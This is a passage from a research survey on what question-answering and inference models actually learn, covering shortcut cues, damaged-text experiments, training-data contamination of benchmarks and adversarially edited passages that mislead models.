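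However, a tenth of the answers were still correct, or roughly 8,700 examples in SQuAD2. Bartolo and colleagues' BERT reached 82.7 F1 on SQuAD after training on only 10,000 ordinary questions. The random answers are also spread over many different strings. In a 120-word passage, a random three-word string can start in more than 100 places, so any particular wrong string has a probability below 1%, compared with 10% for the correct answer. A model that could already read fairly well after pretraining might still perform well despite this much noise, even if no question were trivial.

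The scores near zero are probably also due to the training data. Sen and Saffari left the unanswerable examples unchanged, so declining was the only response that training still rewarded consistently. TriviaQA's 0.0 probably means the model declined every question. The SQuAD2 model may also have declined many questions it could have answered.

### Shuffled passages and missing questions

The remaining experiments used normally trained models and changed only the test data. In one, Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences of each passage. In others, they kept only the first half of each question, only its first word, or none of it. For comparison, they wrote a rule that chooses an answer based only on the question's first word: the passage's first person for "who", its first date for "when", its first place for "where", and its first organisation, event or work of art for "what". The table gives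 F1 on all questions, including unanswerable ones.

| Dataset | Undamaged | Shuffled sentences | Half the question | First word | No question | First-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2 | 75.6 | 70.5 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 38.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 64.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 32.4 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
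| NewsQA | 60.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

Shuffling the sentences in each passage lowered the SQuAD2 score by only 5.1 points, which shows that most of the questions don't depend on sentence order. But a human reader could answer many of them from a shuffled passage too, since a single sentence is usually enough. The TriviaQA score fell by 20 points. TriviaQA passages average 746 words and BERT processed at most 384 tokens at a time, so shuffling could put a pronoun and the name it refers to in separate pieces of the passage.

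On SQuAD2, BERT scored much higher with no question (49.5) than with only the question's first word (22.8). Sen and Saffari attribute the increase mainly to unanswerable questions. A model given only "Who" may pick out a person when it should decline to answer. A model given no question can decline every time and be correct on about half the examples, so it could score almost exactly 49.5 without finding a single answer. On the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, Wu and colleagues' no-question model solved only 8.8% of the examples.

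Given only the first word of each question, such as "who" or "when", BERT scored 50.3 on Natural Questions, over two thirds of its normal score. This agrees with the large question-word bias that Wu and colleagues found in that dataset.

Sen and Saffari also inserted "really", "definitely" or "actually" into questions, which lowered scores by 2.1 to 6.1 points even though the answers stayed the same. They then negated every question, so that "Who was the Norse leader" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader". The SQuAD2 model almost never gave the original answer to a negated question, whereas the Natural Questions model gave it nearly as often as before the change. But the SQuAD2 model had probably not learned what negation means. In its training data, 85% of the questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, so it could decline to answer whenever a question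 contained either one.

### Three explanations

These results fit three accounts of what a model learns. The first is that it learns mostly to match words and entity types. The effects of overlap and negation support this, as does the first-word rule, which reaches 19% to 52% of BERT's score, depending on the dataset, without any training. But BERT's much higher scores mean it must use a good deal more than the entity type. The overlap trend is ambiguous, because questions that repeat the passage's wording may be easier for people too, and Sen and Saffari didn't test people.

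Alternatively, models may learn only some of the real skills that reading requires, and these may carry over to similar datasets. The difference between comparison and pronouns in Ray Choudhury and colleagues' experiments supports this account, as does the finding that training on several datasets makes BERT harder to mislead with inserted sentences. Good transfer between similar datasets is weaker evidence, because such datasets also tend to share shortcuts. If a model's skill at comparison depends on particular words, it is hard to tell whether the model has a partial skill or is doing elaborate word matching.

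The third account is that models gain most of their question-answering ability during pretraining. A model can already read to some extent before it sees a question-answering dataset, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it what that dataset's questions look like and how much text to mark as the answer. This would explain why BERT tolerates so many wrong labels, why a modest number of examples from a new dataset raises scores so sharply, and why models used without fine-tuning have smaller drops in score when the dataset changes.

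But fine-tuning must do more than teach a format, because Mikula et al. and Ko et al. each changed how much a pretrained model relied on a shortcut by changing only its fine-tuning data. Pretraining may therefore supply much of the skill, while the fine-tuning data affect whether the model uses that skill or relies on a shortcut.

### Large language models on damaged text

Large language models allow a more direct test of what models learn from pretraining, because they can do these tasks without fine-tuning on a particular dataset. But if such a model still answers correctly after researchers have damaged a question, it may remember the original from its training data. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, a November 2026 study, tested eight large language models to try to separate memory from shortcuts.

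Most of its experiments are on natural language inference. In MNLI, crowdworkers wrote statements that follow from a given sentence, contradict it, or do neither. ANLI is a similar dataset whose writers tried to fool a model, which removed many of the usual cues. The researchers deleted all the nouns from both and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on normal text − chance)

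R is the percentage of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps when the text is damaged. With three labels, chance is 33.3%. Qwen3.8-27B fell from about 89% to 68.5% on MNLI, so its R is 100 × 35.2 / 55.6 ≈ 63%. Damaged text also makes models favour one label, and the researchers corrected for this where possible. Without the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's R on MNLI would appear to be 22% instead of 49%.

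The seven models that answered directly retained 36% to 70% on MNLI but 14% to 29% on ANLI. The eighth, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and retained 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though its results come from only 400 items per task.

Memorization doesn't explain the difference. The researchers searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of two of the models they tested, OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They found the given sentences for over 70% of the items in ANLI's first two parts, but for only 21% of MNLI's. If memorization protected accuracy, the models should have lost less accuracy on ANLI. Accuracy also fell about as much on items whose text was in the data as on the rest.

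A shortcut explains the results better. In MNLI, words such as "not" and "never" often indicate a contradiction, and removing nouns leaves them in place. A simple classifier that saw only the crowdworkers' statements labelled 54.3% of them correctly. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items this classifier could solve than on the others. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", it lost more on those items. But on MNLI, this pattern was clear in only three of the eight models.

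The best evidence comes from items that no model could have seen. The researchers took sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write statements about them, some in MNLI's style and some without its known cues. Volunteers checked the labels, which left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without cues. The first column of figures gives accuracy on undamaged items without cues, and the others give R, all in per cent.

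| Model | Accuracy, no cues | Nouns removed, MNLI style | Nouns removed, no cues | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, no cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
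| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns removed, every model performed better on items written in MNLI's style than on other items. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested performed worse on the MNLI-style items. The models therefore use MNLI's cues, and they can't have memorized these items.

They also scored 93% to 98% on undamaged items that lacked the cues, so they can draw the inference when the known shortcuts aren't available. This strongly supports the view that pretraining supplies the skill. However, the items were fairly easy, most were checked by only one person, and the task isn't extractive question answering.

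Knowledge of biomedicine probably helped the models answer BioASQ's yes/no questions. When the researchers kept the questions whole but reduced the abstracts to nouns and verbs, five models retained 83% to 96% of their above-chance performance, compared with 38% to 47% on MNLI. A high score on damaged text can therefore come from a cue in the wording, from knowledge of the subject, or from questions that can be answered from little of the text. Sen and Saffari's tests can't separate these causes.

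### Whether a dataset is still unseen

For BERT, a dataset counted as unseen if researchers had left it out of fine-tuning. A model trained on much of the public web may have seen the dataset anyway. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways for test questions to get into training data: copies of the dataset's files, blog posts that discuss the questions, instruction-tuning sets that include similar ones, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. New datasets also spread quickly to other sites, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out, so even a recent one may not stay unseen for long.

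Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched several web collections for 1,000 entries from SQuAD. They counted an entry as contaminated if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in the collection. The share of contaminated entries was 40.1% in DCLM-baseline, a large training collection, and 2.7% and 33.0% in two web crawls from early 2025. For reading datasets such as SQuAD, they searched only for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may mean only that the collection includes the article. A model trained on the article may be able to answer some of the questions without having seen them in training.

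A stricter test checks whether a model can recite the questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them continue writing after their answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test set word for word, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When the study counted every recited example as wrong, this model's average score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four.

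Models reproduced much less of the two datasets from the MRQA collection, with none reproducing more than 0.3% of TriviaQA or 3.3% of DROP. These figures are lower limits on the share of questions each model trained on, because a model can train on a question and benefit from it without being able to reproduce it exactly.

Reworded copies of test questions are harder to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3 for examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises. The usual filters combined would have removed less than 1% of these duplicates.

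They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the other half. It didn't improve on a related set of detective puzzles, although its scores there were close to chance, so a small gain would have been hard to see. A model may therefore do well on questions it has never seen because it has trained on others from the same dataset, which makes the test in-domain.

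Developers sometimes include such data on purpose. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on paraphrased training examples from 25 standard benchmarks. Its developers later discovered that they had also included benchmarks meant only for testing. The model's score on one of these, GPQA-Diamond, had risen gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no sudden jump to alert them.

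A large language model that answers SQuAD questions without fine-tuning may have learned to read in general, or it may have been trained on SQuAD or very similar data. This uncertainty complicates the case for pretraining. The high scores on newly written inference items show that memorized questions can't fully explain performance on inference, but they don't show the same for extractive question answering. Researchers could test that by collecting new passages and questions after a model's training has ended.

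### How reliably current models read

Large language models in late 2026 can correctly answer most ordinary questions about a text without fine-tuning, even when the text is new to them. Their remaining errors are mostly wrong answers about text designed to mislead them and occasional mistakes on easy questions.

In *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023) used models from 2023 to study misleading text. They had GPT-4 edit 300 SQuAD passages and 300 NewsQA passages to add cues for a wrong answer or remove cues for the right one. GPT-4 first wrote a distractor sentence, sometimes extended it, and placed it at the start or end of the passage. It then added words between the answer and the nearest word from the question, and reworded the text around the answer to share fewer words with the question. At most steps, Levy and colleagues kept the version that misled GPT-3.5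 most. They checked the results by hand and kept the 490 passages in which the original answer was still correct. The table gives F1 on this set, called ShortcutQA.

| Model | SQuAD, original | SQuAD, edited | NewsQA, original | NewsQA, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4 | 69.8 | 65.6 | 54.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 22.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 91.5 | 76.7 | 56.8 | 50.5 |

GPT-4 lost 17.6 points on SQuAD passages that it had edited itself. GPT-3.5 lost more than twice as much, but this comparison is unfair because Levy and colleagues chose the edits by their effect on GPT-3.5.

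The planted cues caused only part of GPT-4's 17.6-point drop in F1. As a control, Levy and colleagues had GPT-4 extend the same SQuAD passages and rephrase the answer sentences without trying to mislead. Its F1 still fell by 8.2 points, to 79.2, so ordinary rewriting accounts for nearly half of the drop and the use of known shortcuts for the rest. The reasoning models of 2025 still had this weakness, since they scored lower on MuSiQue when distractors were added.

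The best evidence of lapses on easy questions comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average was 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers across repeated tries and variants.

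Small error rates compound quickly under such a rule. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. But Ray Choudhury and colleagues treat consistency as part of competence, and a person who can count mugs in one picture can nearly always do it in the next.

The exam probably understates how reliably these models read. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so it has more than the usual share of questions that models find difficult. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.
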